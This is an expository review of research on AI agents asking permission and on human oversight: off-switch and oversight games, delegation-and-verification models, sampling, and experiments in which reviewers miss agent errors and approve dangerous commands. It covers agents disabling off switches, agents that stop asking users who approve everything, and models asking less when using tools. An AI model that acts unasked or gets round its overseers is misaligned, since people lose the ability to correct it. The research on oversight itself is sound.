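When several agents need answers from the same person, one agent's question can delay the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager with several purchasing agents, each of which lacks one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. An agent can search old orders for the fact, ask the manager, or continue with work that does not depend on it. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

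An agent can do better by asking sooner when it has other work to do. In one of their cases, the records contain the answer half the time and the manager is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the manager answers in 50% of cases. An agent with one other piece of work left should ask immediately, do that work while the manager answers, and search only if the manager is away. The manager then answers in 75% of cases, but this is the most efficient policy overall, so an agent that asks less often isn't necessarily better.

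The manager also cannot rank questions by looking at each task separately. Suppose purchase A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the answer in the records. Purchase B is less urgent, and its answer is probably not in the records. If these are the only two purchases, the manager should answer A first. If a third purchase arrives that only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B first and let A's agent search, because A will probably leave the queue without the manager's help. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In simulations, it reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

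The model assumes that the manager's answers are always correct. If the manager missed mistakes, each question would take the same amount of the manager's time but be less useful, which would strengthen the case for searching first.

### Whether language models follow such rules

According to the theory, an agent should be more willing to ask when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on 156 short scenarios, most in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent is about to move a thumbnail to the Trash in one scenario and delete it permanently in the other. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

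Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. Whether the user had requested the action at all had a much more consistent effect, changing the rate by at least 78 points in every model. The figures for stakes and reversibility are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs also changed something else.

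Every model also asked less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tool tasks with a question. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways and the tool tasks never mentioned permission. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written rule that settled each case, they chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time.

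This is a reason to write the thresholds down instead of leaving each agent to judge for itself. A written rule can easily refer to whether an action is reversible or how much money it involves. A rule about the detection rate is harder to write, because that rate depends on who is reading the prompt.

### The off-switch game

Asking is useful only if the agent then accepts a refusal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent has a reason to let a person stop it. The agent can act at once (which includes disabling its off switch), switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. The agent's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how good the action is, while the person knows.

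If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either way. With the earlier numbers and p = 0.9, waiting is worth 9, acting is worth 5 and switching off is worth 0. Waiting's advantage of 4 over acting is 40(1 − p)q with perfect checking (q = 1) and no penalty for asking, which are the conditions the off-switch game assumes.

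The agent benefits from leaving the switch alone because it learns something about the action from the person's decision. It would learn nothing from a lightning strike that cut the power, since lightning stops good and bad actions alike, so it would do better to protect itself against one. The agent also learns nothing about its proposals from a user who refuses them at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then consider a person who can make mistakes. Whether the agent should wait depends on how its uncertainty compares with the person's unreliability. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler could not judge a fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

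They model human error generously, assuming that people err mostly when little is at stake and hardly ever allow a disaster. That seems right for a slightly careless person who understands the proposal, but someone who lacks the expertise to judge a tax return may miss a ruinous error as easily as a trivial one.

An overconfident agent is hard to correct, but designers cannot solve the problem by making the agent as unsure of itself as possible. An agent that underrates its own knowledge is easy to correct but less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the agent has to choose from.

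### When each side knows something the other does not

In many real tasks, the user knows some of the relevant facts and the agent knows others. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to cover this. In this version, the agent and the person still want the same outcome, and the person still reasons perfectly.

In their File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files and the agent has obtained code to do it. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The user knows only the version, and the agent knows only the type of code. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

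| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Four ways of sharing the decision give four different results:

- **The agent always asks.** On version 1.0, saying yes is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the user agrees. The average is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.
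- **The agent decides alone.** Legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the agent runs it. Modern code is worth (−5 + 5)/2 = 0 whether the agent runs it or not. The average is 0.5.
- **The agent asks only about modern code.** It runs legacy code unasked, for an average of 1. With modern code the user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, for an average of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The overall average is 1.75.
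- **They share all their information.** The code runs only where it works, and the average is (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

Without communication, the best policy is for the agent to act without permission half the time. If it always asked, a user on version 1.0 would reject legacy code that would have worked, because it might be modern code that would crash the computer. The agent knows legacy code can do little harm, so it does better to run it without asking. A penalty for each question would strengthen the case for this policy, since the agent asks half as many questions as it would if it always asked.

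Garber and colleagues also prove that if either the user or the agent knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make every decision without loss, even if it does not know the whole situation. An agent that has all of the user's relevant information therefore never needs to ask. For example, someone who has given a tax agent every document and stated every preference has nothing to add by approving the return.

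Communication can create either situation. In the File Deletion Game, the agent could tell the user the type of code and let the user decide, or the user could tell the agent the version and let the agent decide. Both give the full payoff of 2. The second may be more practical for a user who cannot check, because a version number is easy to pass on, while an explanation of the code helps only someone who understands it.

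### Why better information can mean fewer questions

Since a fully informed user can decide everything, one might expect an agent to ask more often as its user learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it may ask less. In a variant of the game there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code, again all equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
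| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

A user who sees only the first digit of the version refuses whenever that digit is 1 and agrees to 2.0. The agent does best by asking about both types, which gives an average of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

A user who sees the whole number also agrees on version 1.1, because type B gains more there than type A loses. Agreeing is right only for type B, but the user cannot tell which type the agent has. The agent should now ask about type B and run type A without asking. The average rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6, or 1.33.

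A less informed agent may also ask less often. In another example, an agent offers to fix the bugs in a user's program, and only the user knows whether they are a novice or an expert. The fix is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice if there are few, some or many bugs, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. An agent that can distinguish all three levels asks unless there are many bugs, because then the fix benefits everyone. An agent that cannot tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few. In the merged cases it fixes the bugs without asking, because the fix is worth 2 on average, even though it harms an expert with some bugs. The average result falls from 1.83 to 1.67.

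The agent asks less in both examples, but the user gains in one and loses in the other, so how often an agent asks is a poor guide to how well it serves the user. Better information never makes the result worse if the agent and the user both use it perfectly, but it can if the user ignores what they could infer from being asked, for example that the agent asks only about modern code.

Garber and colleagues leave open how common such cases are outside constructed examples. They also warn that the payoffs may omit things people care about, so an agent that skips a question to raise the payoff could still do harm. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses this kind of problem by giving the agent more objectives in an adapted version of the game. One of them penalises any first move that permanently removes future options, which gives the agent a reason beyond the task's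 expected payoff to keep the off switch working.

### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers a single action, but most agents take many in a row, and nobody can watch them all. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), Overman and Bayati model this as a repeated choice. At each step, the agent chooses to play (go ahead) or ask, and at the same time the person chooses to trust or oversee. The person can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the agent's action goes ahead. The person cannot override an agent that plays, because the model is meant for settings where forcing an intervention is impossible or impractical.

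The main guarantee is that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing at some step, the person does not lose by it. This depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the game is a Markov potential game. Such a game has a single shared quantity, the potential. When either side alone changes its behaviour, its own expected value changes by exactly as much as the potential does. The person's value is therefore the potential plus a remainder that depends only on how the agent behaves.

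The other is the "ask-burden" assumption, which requires that this remainder not fall when the agent stops asking. The proof is that if the agent gains by playing, the potential has risen, and since the remainder has not fallen, the person's value cannot have fallen either. The assumption fails if people benefit separately from being asked, for example because they learn from the questions or want to stay informed.

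The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. The guarantee then holds almost by definition, since whatever helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati therefore present the assumptions as specifications for designers, not as facts about existing agents. Their shared reward subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if any safe combination of behaviours exists, there is one that needs the least oversight, and neither the agent nor the person can safely reduce the penalties further by changing alone. But the designer has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, and there may be nobody who can judge that.

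The guarantee weakens quickly if the rewards differ. If each side's reward differs from the shared reward by up to κ per step, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. If γ is 0.99, the loss can reach 400κ.

The main guarantee also does not rule out a bad outcome in which the person always trusts and the agent always plays. If the person always trusts, asking has a downside and changes nothing, so the agent should always play. If the agent always plays, overseeing is equally pointless, so the person should always trust. Neither can improve the outcome alone, even if the agent's actions are dangerous. An agent that learns from experience would therefore have no reason to keep asking a user who approves everything.

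Training avoided this trap in the experiments. In a simulated grid with lava that the agent had not been trained to avoid, the agent and the overseer each began by intervening about half the time and ended up intervening in about 28% of steps. Violations fell from about 15% to zero. The overseer did not know the way to the goal and could only substitute a random safe move, so a person who can recognise danger may be able to supervise an agent that is better at the task.

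Overman and Bayati also built 144 scenarios involving tools such as email and smart locks. They used 114 to train two language models, one as the agent and the other as the human overseer, and kept 30 for testing. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer learned to step in at nearly the same moments. In these scenarios, the next step was always safe if the agent asked and the overseer stepped in, so the models had to learn when to check but not how to judge whether a proposal was good.

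## Theory of how much checking is worth its cost

The person who answers an agent's questions decides how carefully to check, however well the agent times them. Checking takes time, and someone who delegates to save time may not want to spend that time checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice for a worker who can give a task to an AI system but stays responsible for the result. The worker's employer, which the paper calls the institution, judges the worker by outcomes and does not control how the worker reaches them.

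### The worker's choice

The worker chooses two numbers between 0 and 1. One is d, the probability of giving the task to the AI, and the other is s, the effort spent checking what comes back. Working by hand, the worker succeeds with probability H at a cost of c. The AI succeeds with probability A and costs k to run. If the AI makes a mistake, the worker notices it with probability q(s), the detection rate, and then redoes the task by hand. The chance of success is therefore

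(1 − d)H + d[A + (1 − A)q(s)H].

If v(s) is the cost of the checking effort, the expected total cost is

(1 − d)c + d[k + v(s) + (1 − A)q(s)c].

The worker gains from success, loses from failure and bears the whole cost. The institution has more to gain or lose from the outcome but is affected by only part of the worker's cost.

For any fixed amount of checking, the worker's utility is a straight line in d, the share of tasks delegated. If the line slopes upward, the worker should delegate every task, and if it slopes downward, none. The best choice is therefore always manual work, checked delegation or unchecked delegation, and a tiny change in ability can move the worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. Huang and colleagues found that this jump becomes gradual, with a range of partial delegation, if relying more heavily on the AI has a rising cost of its own.

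### What the worker gains and the institution loses

In their default example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure costs 6, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12 and feels 30% of the worker's cost. The AI is free to run. Manual work costs 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency. Checking costs s, and the detection rate is 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's ability to spot errors. With β at 0.5, manual work costs 2.5, and the results are:

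| | Success rate | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Unchecked delegation | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Checked delegation, α = 1 | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

With a skilled checker, using the AI is worthwhile for both sides, even though it is worse at the task than the worker. At α = 1, the worker chooses an effort of about 0.68 and notices 58% of the AI's mistakes.

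A less skilled worker checks the AI's work only if the first bit of effort is worth more than it costs. Noticing a mistake is worth 8 to the worker, because redoing the task costs 2.5 and has a three in four chance of recovering the difference of 14 between success and failure. The AI errs 35% of the time, and the first bit of effort raises the detection rate by 2α per unit, so its benefit per unit is 0.35 × 8 × 2α, or 5.6α, and its cost is 1. When α is below about 0.18, even a worker who judges the AI accurately does best by delegating without checking. The worker then gains 1.1 compared with working by hand, while the institution loses 1.85.

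The institution can be worse off with AI even when the worker does some checking. At α = 0.3, the worker notices 23% of mistakes and the institution gets 6.25, still less than it had without AI. It breaks even only at an α of about 0.37, where the worker notices 31% of mistakes. Yet if the worker with α = 0.3 checked as hard as possible, the institution would get 7.06 and the worker would lose only 0.1. The worker has no reason to do this, and an employer that sees only outcomes cannot ask for it.

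This conflict disappears for people who work for themselves, since they bear all of the gains and losses. In the model, access to AI never leaves such a person worse off if they know how reliable it is, because they can always ignore it. For example, a more efficient worker with β at 0.8 and little skill at checking gets 3.5 by working manually. If this worker believes that the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true rate is 65%, they will delegate, expecting to get 3.8, but will actually get 3.1.

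### Why a better AI can make things worse

Suppose the same worker knows the AI's exact success rate. At 65%, unchecked delegation is worth 3.1 to the worker, who therefore works by hand, and the institution's utility is 7.2. If the institution then buys an AI that succeeds 70% of the time, delegation is worth 3.8, and the worker switches. The success rate on the job falls from 75% to 70%, and the institution's utility falls to 6.2. The same thing happens with any AI whose success rate is between about 68% and 74%, because the worker prefers to delegate but the institution would be better off if the worker did the job by hand. Above 74%, the institution gains too.

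Better checking can similarly lower the institution's utility. A worker with β = 0.8 switches from manual work to checked delegation when α rises above 0.35. Checking effort rises from zero to about 0.75, but the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 7.0 because the worker still misses about two-thirds of the AI's mistakes. The loss is small and disappears with a little more skill.

Huang and colleagues also consider changing what the institution pays for. In the earlier example of a worker with β at 0.5 and α at 0.3, giving the worker one unit of the institution's benefit from each success raises the detection rate only from 23% to 26%, and the institution ends up with 5.7 instead of 6.25. If the institution instead pays 0.2 per unit of checking effort, the detection rate rises to 31%, and the institution gets 6.56 after paying the reward. Paying for checking works better here because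 the money goes only to the behaviour the institution wants more of. But the institution must be able to observe effort, and a log showing that someone kept a file open for ten minutes is poor evidence of it.

Training can also bring a worker up to standard. If a unit of checking ability and a unit of efficiency cost the same to teach, improving checking ability is usually cheaper. Huang and colleagues assume equal costs for illustration and have no evidence on what either kind of training costs.

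### What the model leaves out

In the model, workers never reject correct output, so checking can only raise the success rate. The model also treats each task separately and keeps the worker's abilities fixed, although someone who delegates everything may get worse at the task and therefore at spotting mistakes in it. Huang and colleagues tested several other simplifications, such as equally difficult tasks and complete rework after every error, and still found workers who gained from delegating while the institution was left worse off. Time pressure made the problem worse, since a worker without enough time to do the task manually may have to delegate it even if checking is ineffective.

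The model also assumes that a worker who finds a mistake fixes it by doing the task personally, so a person who could not do the task gains nothing from noticing a mistake. In practice, that person could refuse the result, send it back or hire an expert. For service agents, the model therefore undervalues checking by users who lack the skill to do the work, although such users also tend to notice fewer mistakes.

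Huang and colleagues showed how the model could be fitted to data, using records of one clinician reading X-rays. Across 38 cases, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings 44.7% of the time when working alone and 39.5% of the time with AI. The AI alone matched them 36.8% of the time. These figures imply a detection rate of about 9%, and according to the fitted model, this clinician should work without AI. The fit required some generous choices. They excluded cases in which the clinician appeared to overrule a correct AI. The clinician also took longer with AI than without it, and they arrived at a time saving by subtracting an estimate of the time spent on data entry.

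### Checking a sample

Huang and colleagues describe a worker who decides how hard to check each delegated task. Someone with thousands of similar results can instead check a random sample to estimate the error rate for all of them. If the agent's error rate is r, the chance that n randomly chosen results contain no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 300 results, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a person who finds no errors in 300 results can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, when a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of results checked.

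The sample size needed hardly depends on how many results the agent produces. Checking 300 results supports the same conclusion whether the agent produced ten thousand or ten million, so sampling takes far less work than reviewing everything.

The calculation assumes, however, that the checker sees every error in the sample. If the checker notices only a share q of them, a result looks faulty with probability rq instead of r, and the limit rises to 3/(nq). A clean sample then says much less:

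| Share of errors noticed | Limit on the error rate after 300 clean results | Clean results needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 300 |
| One in two | 2% | 600 |
| One in seven | 7% | 2,100 |
| One in twenty | 20% | 6,000 |
| None | No limit | No number is enough |

A checker who cannot recognise errors will find none in a sample, however many the agent made. So the checker's detection rate needs to be measured too, for instance by planting known errors among the results. This gives only a rough estimate. If a checker finds 3 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 3% and 38%, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

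The number of results worth checking depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, where a wanted action gains 10 and an unwanted one loses 40, an agent should act without asking if it is right more than 80% of the time. A checker who misses nothing can establish this with 95% confidence from 14 clean results, meaning results in which the checker finds no error. If a wrong action loses 4,000, the agent must be right more than 99.75% of the time, and the checker needs about 1,200 clean results. A checker who notices only one error in seven would need about 100 clean results in the first case and 8,400 in the second.

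Sampling also leaves errors outside the sample uncorrected. An error rate of 1% still means a hundred bad results in ten thousand, which may be tolerable for misfiled receipts but not for deleted databases. A sample's error rate applies only to the agent version and type of task sampled, so a change in either calls for a new sample. The sample must also be random, because reviewing only the results that the agent marks as doubtful misses the mistakes it makes confidently.

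### Oversight as a limited budget

If an agent's error rate is too high to leave its work unchecked, someone has to decide how much to review. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) proposes a Minimum Sufficient Oversight principle, which allocates work to an agent across classes of task to minimize the total burden of oversight while the delegated work still meets a target. The burden of each class rises with the square of the workload, so doubling the workload quadruples the burden.

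If u is the agent's success rate before anyone corrects its work, the best workload for each class is proportional to u√(u(1 − u)), up to a ceiling that depends on the agent's record. This expression is largest when u is 75% and less than a third as large at 99%, so the formula gives an almost flawless agent much less work than a mediocre one. Azevedo's explanation is that reviewers rarely find errors in very strong work. The rarity of errors is a good reason to review the work less, but hardly a reason to delegate less of it. The result comes from using one quantity for both the work delegated and the oversight it receives, and from a measure of burden that becomes very large as the success rate nears 100%.

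A simpler formula in the same paper is more useful. To reach a target success rate T, reviewers must check at least this share of the results:

(T − u)/((1 − u)q).

Suppose the agent succeeds 55% of the time and the target success rate is 80%. Reviewers who catch 65% of errors must check 85% of the agent's output to reach the target. If they catch only 50%, even checking everything would give a success rate of only 77.5%. Hiring more reviewers with the same ability would not help, so under the principle, people should not delegate until the agent or the reviewers improve.

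The formula assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch. If only three-quarters of their corrections worked, as in Huang and colleagues' example, reviewing everything at the original 65% detection rate would still give only 77% accuracy.

Azevedo also describes masking, in which good reviewers hide an agent's poor performance. If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers correct 70% of its errors, 90% of the delivered work is correct. A manager who sees only the delivered work may conclude that the agent deserves more freedom and withdraw the reviewers whose corrections produced that result. In Azevedo's simulations, agents judged by their corrected work received 36% too much authority. The remedy is to record results both before and after correction.

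Even an accurate record of a system's quality goes out of date as that quality declines. Azevedo estimates how long a system can run without intervention by dividing its margin above the target quality by the quality it loses per period. In a reconstructed software project, the best achievable quality was 0.86 and the target was 0.75. Subtracting 0.046 for the complexity of the workflow left a margin of 0.064. Quality fell by 0.012 per period, so the project could run for about five periods before someone had to intervene.

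The supporting evidence comes mainly from simulations that share the theory's assumptions that outcomes are either right or wrong, that reviewers' detection rates never change, and that agents do not adapt to what reviewers look for. The main experiments include no comparison with strong existing methods for allocating review. The detection rate is also hard to estimate, because an organisation has to infer it from reviewed errors, which may not be typical.

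### When checking becomes scarce across the economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem from one organisation to the whole economy. They compare what it costs to automate each task with what it costs a person to verify the result. A firm automates a task if an agent is cheaper than a human worker, and can afford to verify it if checking costs less than a set budget. The two comparisons sort tasks into four groups:

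| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This number can be misleading because the two shares may cover different tasks. Suppose agents can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to verify 60%, but only 20% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet 40% of tasks are ones that agents can do cheaply and nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that this unverified share drives the risk.

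In this model, the cost of verification is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the truth about a result to emerge, divided by the checker's experience. That time can range from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for an investment in a new company. Experience helps because an expert can foresee some outcomes without waiting, but an expert's check may still cost more. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, a checker with twice the experience takes half as long but earns 2.8 times as much per hour, so each check costs about 40% more.

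Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because computing power keeps making automation cheaper while human experience grows slowly. That experience may even shrink, because agents take over the routine work junior staff learn from, and experts who correct agents produce data that can train their replacements. MIT Sloan's summary of the research, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology". In the paper's own model, however, people's ability to check can improve, since better monitoring tools can reveal errors sooner and simulated practice can build experience.

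The forecast depends on which side improves faster, which the paper does not estimate. Its core model takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. The paper also assumes that when AI checks AI, shared blind spots make agents drift from people's intentions much faster, but it does not measure how much faster. Experiments can partly answer whether AI can help people check work they could not have done themselves.

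Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will inevitably turn to sampling because human review cannot keep up with agents' output. Sampling need not weaken oversight of large batches of similar, low-stakes work, since the required sample stays the same size as output grows. It works less well for varied work, rare but disastrous errors, and results whose faults the checker cannot see.

They also find that firms check too little when other people bear part of the harm, as Huang and colleagues' worker does when the employer bears most of it. Suppose a result has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and a check costing 20 would prevent it. The check saves 50 on average, so it is worth doing. A firm that bears only 30% of the loss would save only 15, so it skips the check. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make the firm pay for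 more of the harm it causes. Liability works less well for credence goods, because customers who never discover a fault cannot bring a claim.

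## Experiments on people reviewing what agents do

The value of an approval prompt depends on how many bad proposals the user catches and how many good ones they refuse. Researchers have measured how often people catch errors in plans, single commands, finished answers and web sessions.

### What earlier research on automation found

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less its operator practises and the less the operator knows about what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same now happens to people who supervise AI agents. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from systems other than AI agents. They also draw on research into automation bias, the tendency to accept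 a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. AI researchers usually call accepting wrong output overreliance.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues supports Bainbridge's concern. Across experiments on different degrees of automation, routine performance improved as automation took over more of a task, but people recovered less well when the automation failed.

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. People can still do better with AI than without it, but an agent that is already more accurate than its user may do worse if the user makes the final decision. To test whether review helps, researchers need to compare a reviewed agent with the same agent without review. Many studies compare the reviewed agent only with a person working without an agent,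 or with another kind of review.

### Reviewing a plan and its steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared an agent with and without human involvement. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan and carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers divided 248 participants into four groups of about 60. One group could only watch, another could edit the plan, a third could correct each step, and the fourth could do both. Everyone did the same six tasks. The agent's plans for exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair had flaws, while its plans for setting alarms, booking flights and touring Japan were correct.

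Involving people made little difference overall. The agent alone got the right result in 54% of tasks, compared with 53% when people could correct the steps, 47% when they could edit the plan and 56% when they could do both. None of these differences was statistically reliable.

The averages hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one of them. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, and 10% to 13% did with editing. On the Japan trip, the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting people correct each step raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. People also made good plans worse. The alarm task succeeded 95% of the time when people were not involved and 75% when they could edit only the plan.

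He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit plans, an average of about 13% of participants distrusted the flawed plans, and about 13% distrusted the correct ones. Their distrust was therefore no more useful for identifying flawed plans than rejecting plans at random.

This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because a flawed plan could still work. The agent completed the credit card task 78% of the time without help. The currency plan is a cleaner test because it could not succeed as written, and only 11% to 20% of these participants distrusted it. The plans were neatly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for, and He and colleagues suspect this made them too plausible.

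Approving a good plan also did not ensure a correct result. Of 717 cases with a top-rated plan, 235 ended in a wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. Participants who were involved also had to make more mental effort and felt less confident. The success rates are out of date, since today's agents rarely fail at tasks such as setting an alarm. The trust ratings may be less outdated, because newer models write plans that are at least as plausible.

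### Reviewing finished work

Many users would rather leave an agent running and check its work at the end. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who were already familiar with AI agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

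In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. These are the results for the attempts that ran to the end:

| Task | Attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a pizza to a restaurant cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These errors remained after a person had been involved, so they do not show how many others the participants caught. The aquarium task gives a better idea of how often they caught errors. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, the cart held only two items, but the agent's log listed three, and the participant read the log and believed it.

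The second study compared three kinds of summary of a finished job, all of which the researchers prepared by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification display was a checklist of the answer's requirements, followed by the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wanted no guest passes.

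| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. But the flowchart may have done worst because it showed mainly the agent's process, and people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. An agent can visit sensible websites in a sensible order and still copy the wrong price.

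For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that combined the checklist and the assumptions with the agent's full record, so that clicking on a requirement led to the evidence for it. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the original one for the rest. The researchers report the effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

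Participants who correctly identified an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one (g = −0.65). Accuracy barely changed, rising from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 (g = 0.85). These estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants. The 95% interval for the effect on time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero, and the interval for the effect on misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

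The published averages also imply that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the old display and none with the new. They caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, though the new one may have helped them find errors sooner. With the new display, participants were more confident when they had missed an error than when they had found one.

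The checklist may have caused some of this misplaced confidence, because it put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. The 54% detection rate may be higher than it would be in ordinary use. Participants had a browser and spent almost four minutes on each answer, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

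### Approving one command at a time

People answering approval prompts have to judge much more quickly, often with little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command to run a setup script, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

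Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on such prompts. In auto mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check that blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm.

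The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic check stopped 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The check missed 116 commands, and testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. Using both together would have raised the share stopped from 89% to only 89.6%.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed the same. This fits habituation, in which people respond less to something the more they see it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that habitual approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. But habituation cannot fully explain the result, since testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early on.

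The study has clear limits. Anthropic makes both the agent and the automatic check, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so people may read prompts more carefully on their own projects. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% is a difference between different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the command. If people who approve quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop is due to who they were rather than how tired they had become.

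The experiment also did not compare how often the testers and the automatic check stopped harmless commands, and Anthropic gives no figure for either. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's separate data from real sessions, in which users approved nearly every prompt, cannot supply the missing figures because most of those commands were probably harmless.

When dangerous commands are rare, a check's false-alarm rate matters a great deal, so its detection rate is not enough to judge it by. If 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, a check that stops 89% of them and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones will block about 9 dangerous commands and 100 harmless ones. That may still be a good trade, since a blocked agent can often find another route.

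### Counting both kinds of mistake

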